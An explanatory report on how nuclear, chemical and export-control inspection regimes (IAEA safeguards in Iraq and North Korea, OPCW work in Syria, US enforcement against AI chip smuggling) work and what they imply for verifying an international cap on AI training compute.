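Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear center at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. They accounted for all the declared reactor fuel and correctly reported that none of it had been diverted.

Meanwhile Iraq was running a large secret weapons program. It was developing centrifuges and trying to enrich uranium with calutrons, a type of huge electromagnetic machine that the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned. Some of the secret work went on at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings near those that the inspectors visited. Routine inspections gave them access only to the points where declared material was, not to neighboring buildings. The agency could in principle demand a "special inspection" elsewhere, but it had no evidence of where to look.

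Inspectors uncovered the program after Iraq lost the Gulf War. The ceasefire terms of April 1991 gave them the right to go anywhere, and a defector and American intelligence helped them decide where to look. That June, a team at Fallujah photographed trucks hurrying away with calutron parts while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the enrichment program within days.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from its declared and safeguarded reactor fuel and make one bomb before inspectors could react. Inspectors visited that November and found the fuel in place. The Gulf War interrupted the effort, which outsiders learned about only in 1995. Inspections were about six months apart, so Iraq might have had time to remove and process the fuel between visits.

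Iraq shows how little ordinary inspectors can find if they see only what a state chooses to show them. It also complicates the idea that a weak inspectorate is enough. The inspectors who exposed Iraq's nuclear program were few and lightly equipped, but a coalition of armies had defeated the country, and its government accepted the searches under threat of more war.

### North Korea in 1992

The next case depended on traces of material too small to see. North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its first declaration, North Korea reported about 90 grams of plutonium, roughly one percent of a significant quantity, and said it had separated the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single experiment in 1990.

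Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the plant at Yongbyon with cloths and took samples of nuclear waste, which laboratories could use to work out when the plutonium had been separated. Fresh plutonium from a reactor contains some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again from zero. The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 therefore shows how long ago the plutonium was separated, even in a tiny sample. The ratio is about 5 percent after one year, 10 percent after two, and 16 percent after three.

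The ages of the samples from Yongbyon indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium in 1989, 1990 and 1991, although it had declared only one separation. The mix of plutonium isotopes in the waste also did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown the inspectors, so there had to be more that they had not seen.

The agency could not tell whether the missing amount was grams or kilograms, and American intelligence thought it could be enough for one or two bombs. Two sites near the plant seemed likely to hold waste that would show how much was missing. American satellite photographs showed that North Korea had tried to disguise the sites, and in February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board then declared North Korea in violation and referred the case to the UN Security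 Council.

A few inspectors detected North Korea's lie using some cloths and good mass spectrometers, instruments that sort atoms by weight. They needed no military advantage over the country. But they had entered the plant with permission, and they could not go further once that permission ended.

Environmental sampling has since become routine. The IAEA can send swipes to its own laboratory near Vienna or to others in a network of 26 qualified laboratories, which it lists as being in 13 countries and the European Commission. The United States, Russia and China all have laboratories in the network, so a government that distrusts one country's analysts may accept their result if a rival country's analysts have reproduced it.

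### The Additional Protocol

The agency responded to Iraq in two stages. It immediately adopted the measures its existing agreements allowed, including environmental sampling and earlier reporting of new plants. The old rule let states submit a plant's design as late as 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Since 1992, the agency has asked for the design as soon as a state decides to build.

Other measures needed new legal authority. The agency's board approved them in 1997 as the Model Additional Protocol, which each state can choose to adopt. States that adopt it also declare uranium mines, research that doesn't involve nuclear material, the manufacture of sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts, and exports of that equipment. Together, these declarations let analysts check whether a country's nuclear activities make sense as a whole. For example, if a country makes centrifuge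 parts but has no enrichment plant, analysts will ask where the parts are going.

The protocol also gives inspectors "complementary access". They can visit any building on a nuclear site, normally with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there for an inspection. They can go to other declared places to resolve a question, and can ask to take environmental samples at undeclared locations. The state may protect commercial secrets, and if it can't provide access to an undeclared location, it has to try to satisfy the agency another way. These powers are substantial, but they fall well short of the right inspectors had in Iraq after the war to go anywhere.

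The IAEA decides where to focus its efforts by working out the routes each state could take to a bomb. It says it classes a route as near-term if it would take two years or less and as long-term if it would take five or more. It gives the most attention to short routes and to those that involve separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, so a country with an enrichment plant can expect more visits than one with a single research reactor.

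The IAEA says that without the protocol it cannot provide credible assurance that a state has no undeclared material. Syria had no protocol, and inspectors had not found a building at Dair Alzour before Israel bombed it in 2007. The agency considers it very likely that the building was a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared.

Even with the protocol, the agency is slow to conclude that a country is hiding nothing. In 2025 it applied safeguards in 190 states, 138 of which had both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in only 75 of those 138, according to El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*. For the other 63 it could vouch only for declared material because its evaluations were still under way, which doesn't imply that those states were hiding anything. Nearly three decades after the protocol was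 introduced, the agency gives its full assurance for fewer than half of the states it inspects.

### Staff, equipment and money

This is a fairly small operation. The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 at more than 1,400, according to El Balad's report on the agency's latest safeguards statement. That averages about two per location per year, though sensitive plants get far more and many small sites get fewer.

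In 2025 the IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Most of its equipment is specialized but not exotic. The IAEA counts about 55,600 items in its safeguards inventory, which cost over €259 million.

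The agency has a few hundred inspectors. According to NEI Magazine, they spent over 14,000 calendar days in the field in 2023, an average of about 38 people worldwide on any day. The agency counts travel and rest in this total. New inspectors take a six-month introductory course, which 11 people completed in the year to June 2025.

The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 gives nuclear verification €171.4 million, or 39 percent of its operational part, according to *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). In 2024, the agency had more than 240,000 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards, each roughly enough for one bomb, according to an IAEA speech reproduced by Energy Jobline (2025). The agency thus spends roughly €700 a year on each significant quantity.

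That figure excludes outside help and what operators and national authorities spend on their own accounting. Twenty-three states and the European Commission help develop equipment and train inspectors, and member states' intelligence services sometimes supply the tip that starts an investigation. An AI inspectorate with the same budget would need similar help or have to do much more of the work itself.

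A state can reject individual inspectors or stop admitting them, however large the IAEA's budget is. The IAEA (2026) reports that it has done no field verification in Iran since February 2026.

### Which of these tools could work for AI

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examines 24 of the agency's verification tools individually instead of arguing about an "IAEA for AI" as a whole, an idea people often dismiss because the technologies are so different. For each tool, Krawec looks for an equivalent in model development and in computing hardware, and considers how technically complex it would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would want to implement it, and how soon they could. Many of the tools depend on measuring nuclear material, but several don't.

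Krawec discusses three safeguards tools in detail and rates the Open Source Information System most feasible. It is a database of news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts, updated twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility and predicts its relevance. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and records of hardware shipments, and independent researchers could build it without permission from any government or company.

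Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. States can give the IAEA more than their agreements require, such as extra trade data or more frequent reports. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks, and they could add summaries of the compute they use. Krawec thinks they might do so to avoid stricter laws, but the reporting would depend on their consent.

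Krawec gives her lowest rating to the physical inventory listing, an itemized account of all the nuclear material in one place. The equivalent would be a confidential list of all the chips, servers, memory and networking equipment in a data center. She calls the idea conceptually sound but rates it low because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists, and no such body exists.

This ranking is almost the reverse of what an enforcer of a compute cap would want. The inventory would show how many chips a party has, while the database mostly collects what people have chosen to publish. Krawec's ratings measure how soon somebody could start, and the obstacle to starting the inventory, the most useful tool, is a lack of authority. Compiling it would be routine work for any data center operator.

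She also credits much of the IAEA's success to overlapping evidence. The agency compares what states report, what inspectors find and what other sources reveal, so a state that cheats has to keep all three consistent. North Korea could control what it declared but not the americium in its waste. An AI inspectorate could use the same principle even where the IAEA's instruments don't apply.

### How chips differ from fissile material

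Chips are easier to control than plutonium in one respect. They are solid objects that a manufacturer can number, and they can be counted without measurement error if nobody falsifies the count. A data center is therefore more like a reactor, which holds its fuel in separate assemblies, than a reprocessing plant, where plutonium can get stuck in the pipes and measurements of it have some error.

A count of chips can still contain bookkeeping errors, which matter when the numbers are large. Suppose a country declares five million H100s, and inspectors cannot trace 1 percent of them because of breakages, resale and clerical mistakes. At 40 percent of full speed, those 50,000 chips could perform 10^27 FLOP, the training limit in Aguirre's proposal, in about 19 months, and 10^25 FLOP in six days. The same accounts might therefore be accurate enough to enforce a high cap but not a low one.

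Chips also lack a radiation signature. Plutonium and uranium emit radiation that a handheld instrument can identify, and processing them leaves particles that can expose an undeclared activity years later. A chip used in a forbidden training run looks just like one that wasn't. Swipe samples like those taken at Yongbyon would not reveal a chip's past use, so its activity has to be recorded at the time and the records protected from tampering.

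Most civilian nuclear material is unsuitable for a bomb until someone enriches or reprocesses it, which takes special plants that few countries have, so the agency can concentrate on those plants. Chips in lawful everyday use need no such conversion, since an operator can switch them from serving customers to training a model by loading different software. Seals are also less useful for chips, because a working chip has to exchange data all day, while a cask of spent fuel can stay shut for years. A seal on a chip's rack would show only that nobody had removed the chip.

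A state with separated plutonium might need only weeks to make the parts of a bomb, so the agency has to notice the loss quickly. Chip inspectors may have the advantage of more time, perhaps months, because a party with diverted chips still has to complete a training run.

Finally, chip performance keeps changing, so a significant quantity for chips would need regular revision. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as they are today, so the IAEA has been able to use the same significant quantities for decades. Reaching 10^27 FLOP in a year takes about 80,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed, but only about 20,000 chips that are four times as fast. An inspectorate that kept its threshold at 80,000 chips would therefore let through four times as much computing as it intended.

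## How chemical weapons inspections work

Nearly everything the chemical industry makes is lawful, which is a problem for its inspectors that chip inspectors would share. Phosgene, for example, caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, bans developing, making, stockpiling and using chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks that the convention's 193 member states comply.

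The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, whether or not they are on its lists. In February 2026 five European governments reported finding epibatidine, a toxin first identified in a South American frog, in samples from the body of Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. Epibatidine is not on any of the lists, but using it to kill someone is still a use of chemical weapons, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). The lists only determine what governments must declare and where inspectors go. A compute cap could similarly ban any training run above the limit and use cluster size only to decide which buildings to inspect.

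### Schedules, thresholds and routine visits

The Convention lists chemicals in three schedules and has a fourth category for plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk.

| Category | Example | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above | Notice | Inspections in 2025 |
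|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 grams, for research or medicine | All declared facilities | 24 hours | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne for most | 10 tonnes for most | 48 hours | 49 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many solvents and pesticides | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 130 |

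Each government collects declarations from its companies and passes them to the OPCW. The thresholds for inspection are generally ten times those for declaration, according to India's National Authority CWC, which handles the country's declarations. The OPCW therefore knows about many more plants than it can inspect.

On a routine visit, inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and check that nobody there is making Schedule 1 chemicals. The American Chemical Society calls these visits cooperative events. Inspectors also visit factories that handle no listed chemicals, because some have flexible equipment that could be switched to making a nerve agent. This is similar to checking that a data center full of lawful work isn't also running a forbidden training job.

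Industry inspections are rare. The OPCW made 200 in 2025, in 39 countries, and planned 210 for 2026. More than 5,000 industrial sites had been declared by 2014, according to the American Chemical Society. At 200 inspections a year, visiting each of them once would take more than 25 years. A company that cheats at an ordinary factory would probably go years without a visit, though it couldn't predict when inspectors would come.

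### A hundred inspectors and an unpaid bill

The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari. Its 2026 budget is €82.9 million, including €33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The verification budget is about a fifth of what the IAEA spends on nuclear verification. Most inspectors have to leave after seven years. The OPCW blames this rule for losses of expertise, although it can now rehire some former inspectors.

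The OPCW is short of money even for this small budget. By October 2026 the United States had paid only 20 percent of its €17 million contribution for the year, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*. The OPCW had used up its €8 million reserve, and its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operations would pause in December. A large contributor can evidently disrupt an inspectorate of this kind by not paying its share, even if it never turns an inspector away.

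### Supervised destruction

Members that own chemical weapons have to declare and destroy them. Inspectors stay at the destruction plants while they run, count the munitions going in, and use seals, cameras and samples to confirm that no chemicals are diverted. The United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in July 2023.

Most of the remaining chemical weapons are old or abandoned. Japan left many in China during the Second World War. By the end of January 2026, Japan had destroyed 149,378 of the 174,417 items declared so far, and the OPCW had verified their destruction. The work is slow, but neither government is trying to hide the weapons from the inspectors.

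### Challenge inspections and managed access

The Convention's much stronger tool for suspected violations is the challenge inspection, which any member can demand at any place in another member's territory, declared or not. The accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The accused state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. It then has up to 108 hours to let the team inside the perimeter that the accuser named, while inspectors watch the exits. The inspection itself can last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

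Governments accepted these inspections partly because of managed access, a set of rules that let the host protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The host may remove papers, shroud equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to whether particular banned chemicals are present, so that inspectors don't learn a company's recipes. It can also offer random selective access, in which inspectors choose only some of the rooms or buildings to see. If the host withholds anything, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withheld is irrelevant.

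Managed access would be useful in data centers, where owners have valuable secrets, but the timetable would give them too much time to hide evidence. Four and a half days is not always enough to clean a chemical plant, since traces can survive, but it is plenty of time to stop a training run and erase the files. Guards at the gate would notice a truckload of servers leaving, but they would not notice someone deleting files inside.

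### Why nobody has used the strongest tool

No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). No one has requested the Convention's formal procedure for investigating an alleged chemical attack either. The OPCW trains for both every year.

Countries have often suspected violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention, so deterrence probably doesn't explain why none has requested a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the Convention in its early years but never asked for an inspection. After an attack in April 2018 killed about 43 people in Douma, a Syrian town held by rebels, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) argued for a first request, but no country made one.

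A country that suspects another of cheating has several reasons not to request an inspection. The request can reveal what its spies know and prompt a request in return, and if the inspectors find nothing, the suspect can claim to have been cleared. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that formal challenges tend not to happen when a great power backs the suspect.

Governments have found other ways to use the inspectors. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, credits the OPCW with handling a range of lesser failures through informal clarification and technical help. States have also invited inspectors onto their own territory after poisonings or attacks, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury and Ukraine has done three times during its war with Russia. In Ukraine, inspectors confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that is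 illegal as a weapon of war. These missions can establish what substance someone used, but they don't give inspectors access to the suspect's laboratories, which was the point of a challenge inspection.

The OPCW's power to act without a request is less clear. The International Peace Institute (2017) argues that the director-general has an inherent power to send a fact-finding mission when allegations are serious enough. But in March 2026 the director-general told the Executive Council that the secretariat had no authority to act on its own initiative over alleged chemical attacks in Sudan.

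Members also let their preparations lapse when inspections go unused. By May 2025, 51 had not designated the points of entry that inspectors would use, and 107 had not provided information about radio frequencies. These gaps would matter little in a routine inspection, but they could delay a team with 12 hours' notice by days. The same could happen under an AI treaty if every urgent inspection had to begin with one government accusing another.

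### Syria declares its weapons

The OPCW's hardest case began on August 21, 2013, with a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus. *US envoy welcomes restoration of Syria's rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (Sio, 2026) puts the death toll at more than 1,400. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility. It joined the Convention the next month to ward off airstrikes, according to *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (Associated Press, 2026).

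Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships took them out of the country in 2014, during a civil war, and other member states destroyed them. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's list, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). This was a lot of disarmament for a small inspectorate, but it covered only what Syria had chosen to declare.

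The OPCW began looking for gaps in Syria's chemical weapons declaration in 2014. Over the years it reported 26 unresolved issues, involving possibly large quantities of chemical agents and munitions. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a research center in Barzah. Almost five years later, Syria still hadn't provided the information they requested about it, according to the United Nations' *Syria’s Chemical Weapons Declaration Still Inaccurate, Unfinished*.

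Chemical attacks continued too. OPCW investigators concluded that Assad's forces used sarin at Ltamenah in March 2017 and chlorine at Saraqib in February 2018. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical and is not on any of the schedules, so no system of declarations would have taken it away from them.

### Naming the attacker

At first the OPCW's own missions could report whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who had done it. A joint team with the United Nations named culprits until late 2017, when Russia, Assad's ally, blocked its renewal in the Security Council. In June 2018 the OPCW's members held a vote that Russia could not veto and gave the secretariat the job of identifying attackers in Syria.

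The resulting team had issued five reports on seven attacks by January 2026, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The latest covers an attack on a cave system in Kafr Zeita that injured 35 people on October 1, 2016. The team found "reasonable grounds" to believe that a helicopter controlled by the Tiger Forces, an air force unit, had dropped at least one pressurized cylinder. It reached this finding more than nine years after the attack, with help from the government that replaced Assad's.

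Good evidence hasn't persuaded everyone. In September 2026, Russia's UN ambassador accused the OPCW of politicizing its work and said he had "reasonable doubts" about its findings, according to The National's *Syria begins destroying chemical weapon materials in break with Assad era* (2026). The OPCW's power to name attackers still applies only to Syria. Britain wants the OPCW to name attackers in Ukraine too, but OPCW members would have to decide on that separately.

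### What the OPCW could make Syria do

In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, reveal the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017 and resolve the gaps in its declaration. Syria did none of these things, and in April 2021 the OPCW's members suspended its right to vote, along with other privileges. No member had received that penalty before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The suspension had little visible effect, and by 2023 the OPCW could not arrange the next round of consultations with Damascus.

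In September 2013, the Security Council passed a resolution threatening measures against Syria if it failed to comply, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions in February 2017. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base that April and struck again with Britain and France a year later, but neither attack led Syria to submit a complete declaration of its chemical weapons.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors back in. The inspectors now have information that more than 100 sites beyond the 26 declared ones may have been used in the weapons program. By May 2026 they had visited more than 20. They had also found a chemical warfare agent in buried barrels, interviewed former weapons experts and received more than 50,000 pages of documents.

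That month they also found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Syria then added a production facility and two storage facilities to its declaration, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. It regained its voting rights in July. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction there since 2014. Defence24 points out that the bombs were empty, and 19 of the 26 issues were still open.

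Inspectors can arrive too late even when the host government is willing and they know where to look. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Dangerous conditions delayed the inspectors' visit until late January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on December 24 and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. The inspectors saw pieces there that may have come from the cylinders.

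For a decade, inspectors could show from samples, records and interviews that Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was incomplete. But they couldn't find most of what was missing while Assad's government controlled the sites and the people who knew about them. They gained the most access because of a threat of airstrikes in 2013 and a rebel victory in 2024, and the OPCW caused neither. A body policing a compute cap could likewise prove that a country's account of its chips was false and still have no way to find the missing ones.

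### What other treaties suggest for AI

Syria is a single, extreme case. The Alva Myrdal Centre's database, which draws on some 30 agreements, gives a broader view. Its two-party treaties rely mostly on mutual inspection, in which each side inspects the other. For example, thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Treaties with many parties far more often use institutional inspectors, who work for a new or existing organization. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this is because hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and because a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

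Institutions also do most of the checking when one party suspects another. They conduct nine of the 13 challenge verifications in the database, although they account for only 21 percent of all mechanisms, according to Uppsala University. Thirteen is a small number, and a treaty right to challenge can go unused for decades.

Remote monitoring is eight to nine times as common when an institution does the inspecting as when the parties inspect each other. Institutions can spread the cost of cameras, seals and sensor networks over many sites and years. For example, the organization preparing to police the nuclear test ban has 337 facilities worldwide for detecting explosions. By contrast, all ten clauses that forbid interference with a state's own satellites and sensors (its "national technical means") are in two-party treaties.

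Andersson Sundén and colleagues use these patterns to design an inspectorate for AI with three layers:

1. A monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with whatever companies volunteer.
2. Inspectors would visit sites when the data looked odd or a member asked, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities.
3. Certain anomalies in computing would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government had to make an accusation.

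The proposed AI inspection body would be modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has long experience with private industry. Staffing is expected to be difficult, since arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection methods would also need constant revision, because AI changes much faster than chemical weapons do.

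The automatic trigger addresses the reason challenge inspections have gone unused. If it is too sensitive, inspectors would spend their time on power surges and broken meters, but if it isn't sensitive enough, a careful cheater could stay below the threshold. Members might also fight over the threshold, since whoever sets it partly decides whom the inspectors visit. Even when the trigger sends inspectors to a site, the host still has to let them in.

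## How export controls on AI chips are enforced

The United States already runs the nearest thing to a worldwide system for policing AI chips. Since October 2022 it has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China. These controls limit who may have chips rather than how much anyone may compute, so they aren't a compute cap. But the officials who enforce them, like those who would enforce a cap, have to track chips, look for missing ones, judge evidence and punish violators. They do this without a treaty and against the Chinese government's wishes, so they have little of the access that states have granted to nuclear and chemical inspectors.

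The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the export controls. The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, including Nvidia chips, most of which are made in Taiwan.

### From license to penalty

A company that wants to sell controlled chips to a restricted country applies to BIS for a license, naming the buyer, the final user and the purpose. Since January 2026, BIS has considered sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to Chinese buyers case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits a seller's shipments to China to half the amount it ships to American customers. It also requires the buyer to screen its own customers and the chips to pass tests in the United States.

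At this stage BIS has little evidence beyond documents. It can send someone to check on a buyer before it decides on a license, but it did so only 54 times in fiscal year 2025, for goods of every kind. It learns even less about sales that need no license, and until November 2026 most sales to data centers in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand didn't need one.

BIS can detain or seize goods in transit, and it reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures in fiscal 2025. American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments of AI chips that they thought likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

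After delivery, an official may visit the buyer to check that the goods are there and in use as promised. BIS made 1,786 of these visits in fiscal 2025. Including the 54 earlier checks, the total was 1,840 in 73 countries, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*. An official who finds the right servers knows where they were that day, but the owner could move them the next. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

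When BIS finds a violation, it can send a warning letter, impose a fine or bar a company from receiving American exports. It can also put a foreign company on the Entity List, so others need a license to supply it. Federal prosecutors handle criminal cases and won convictions against 65 people and companies in fiscal 2025. The two largest recent settlements concerned other parts of the chip industry. Cadence Design Systems paid $95 million over chip-design software and hardware, and Applied Materials paid $252 million over manufacturing equipment.

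### Staff and money

David Peters, who runs export enforcement at BIS, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that the bureau had collected about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution in fiscal 2025, against funding of about $191 million. At the same hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said that BIS had only 11 export control officers checking on buyers abroad, according to Mangalorean's *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. But the bureau's fiscal 2027 budget request puts the number of these officers at 25 and would raise it to over 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The sources don't explain the discrepancy, but 11 might be the number of filled posts and 25 the number authorized.

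The officers carried out about 88 percent of the 1,840 checks, or roughly 1,620, which is 147 each if there were 11 officers and 65 each if there were 25. Chips were only one of the goods they checked, since BIS also controls exports of machine tools, aircraft parts and much else.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has fewer than 200 special agents in the United States. The Atlantic reported in November 2026 that three or four of them at a time were guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead of investigating. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had left in 18 months, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. He asked for enforcement funding to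 rise from $122 million to $301 million, according to Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era*.

### How many chips reached China

There is no official count of smuggled chips, but the most detailed public estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch is 90 percent confident that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is hardware with the performance of one H100 chip.) Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's.

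The 660,000 chips are scattered among many buyers. If one party held them all and ran them at 40 percent of full speed, it could reach 10^27 FLOP, the training limit in Aguirre's proposal, in about six weeks.

Epoch reasoned that every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach somebody in China, so it estimated total smuggling at both points.

| Estimate | Starting point | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
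|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion | Alleged cases outside China | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale | Sellers inside China | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | Weighted blend of both | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch's diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations, which together allege about 282,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that total. Epoch discounts the allegations, since some may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumes that a quarter of all diverted compute comes to light, but considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. It chose these numbers partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. No one has measured the detection rate for chips, and uncertainty about it accounts for much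 of the width of the final range.

Epoch calculated its resale estimate by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had found dozens of sellers, some with a handful of chips and some with thousands. Epoch assumed there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling.

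The two methods agree fairly well, but their ranges are so wide that some agreement was likely. The combined range is narrower partly because Epoch averaged the two. Averaging helps only to the extent that their errors are independent, and some of the same chips probably appear in both. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk are broadly similar, but they are not fully independent evidence, because Epoch's resale model and ChinaTalk's estimate both build on the Center's.

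Trade statistics provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Anyone with access to both countries' customs data could have found this gap, which is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### The servers sold through Thailand

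The largest alleged case involves servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a company co-founder, with conspiring with a sales manager and a contractor to divert servers to China. Police arrested Liaw and the contractor, while the sales manager remained a fugitive, according to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. No court has yet tested the allegations.

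Prosecutors say the scheme moved about $2.5 billion worth of servers through a Southeast Asian buyer they call "Company-1", including more than $500 million worth between April and mid-May 2025. Bloomberg identified the buyer as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, and named the Chinese technology group Alibaba among the final customers. Alibaba denies doing any business with OBON and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centers, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. The defendants allegedly deceived the staff responsible for checking that the servers had stayed where they belonged.

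A simple power calculation would have raised suspicion without a site visit. Epoch estimates that about 80,000 chips were shipped. Even if all of them were H100s, they would need about 100 megawatts before cooling, and many were newer models that use more. Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centers, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. A little-known company would have needed a large part of the country's capacity. The indictment alleges that Company-1 couldn't store or use the quantities it was buying.

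Officials say Nvidia should have noticed. Nvidia replies that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity for America and that servers can help a young company raise money for data center space. Companies sometimes order chips before they have a building for them, but the chips then have to sit in a warehouse, and an inspector can ask to see it and the electricity contract. BIS put a hold on the manufacturer's shipments to Company-1 long before the indictment became public.

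The other very large case in Epoch's database was also discovered by counting chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch allows that none of the missing 50,000 may have gone to China. Commerce says it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The company went on the Entity List only on November 23, 2026, although the Treasury and State Departments, among others, had supported listing it.

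### Locating a chip by signal delay

Checking one warehouse at a time is slow, so several proposals would have chips report where they are. The most promising method measures how long a signal takes. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns it, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so:

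maximum distance = round-trip time × 300 km per millisecond ÷ 2

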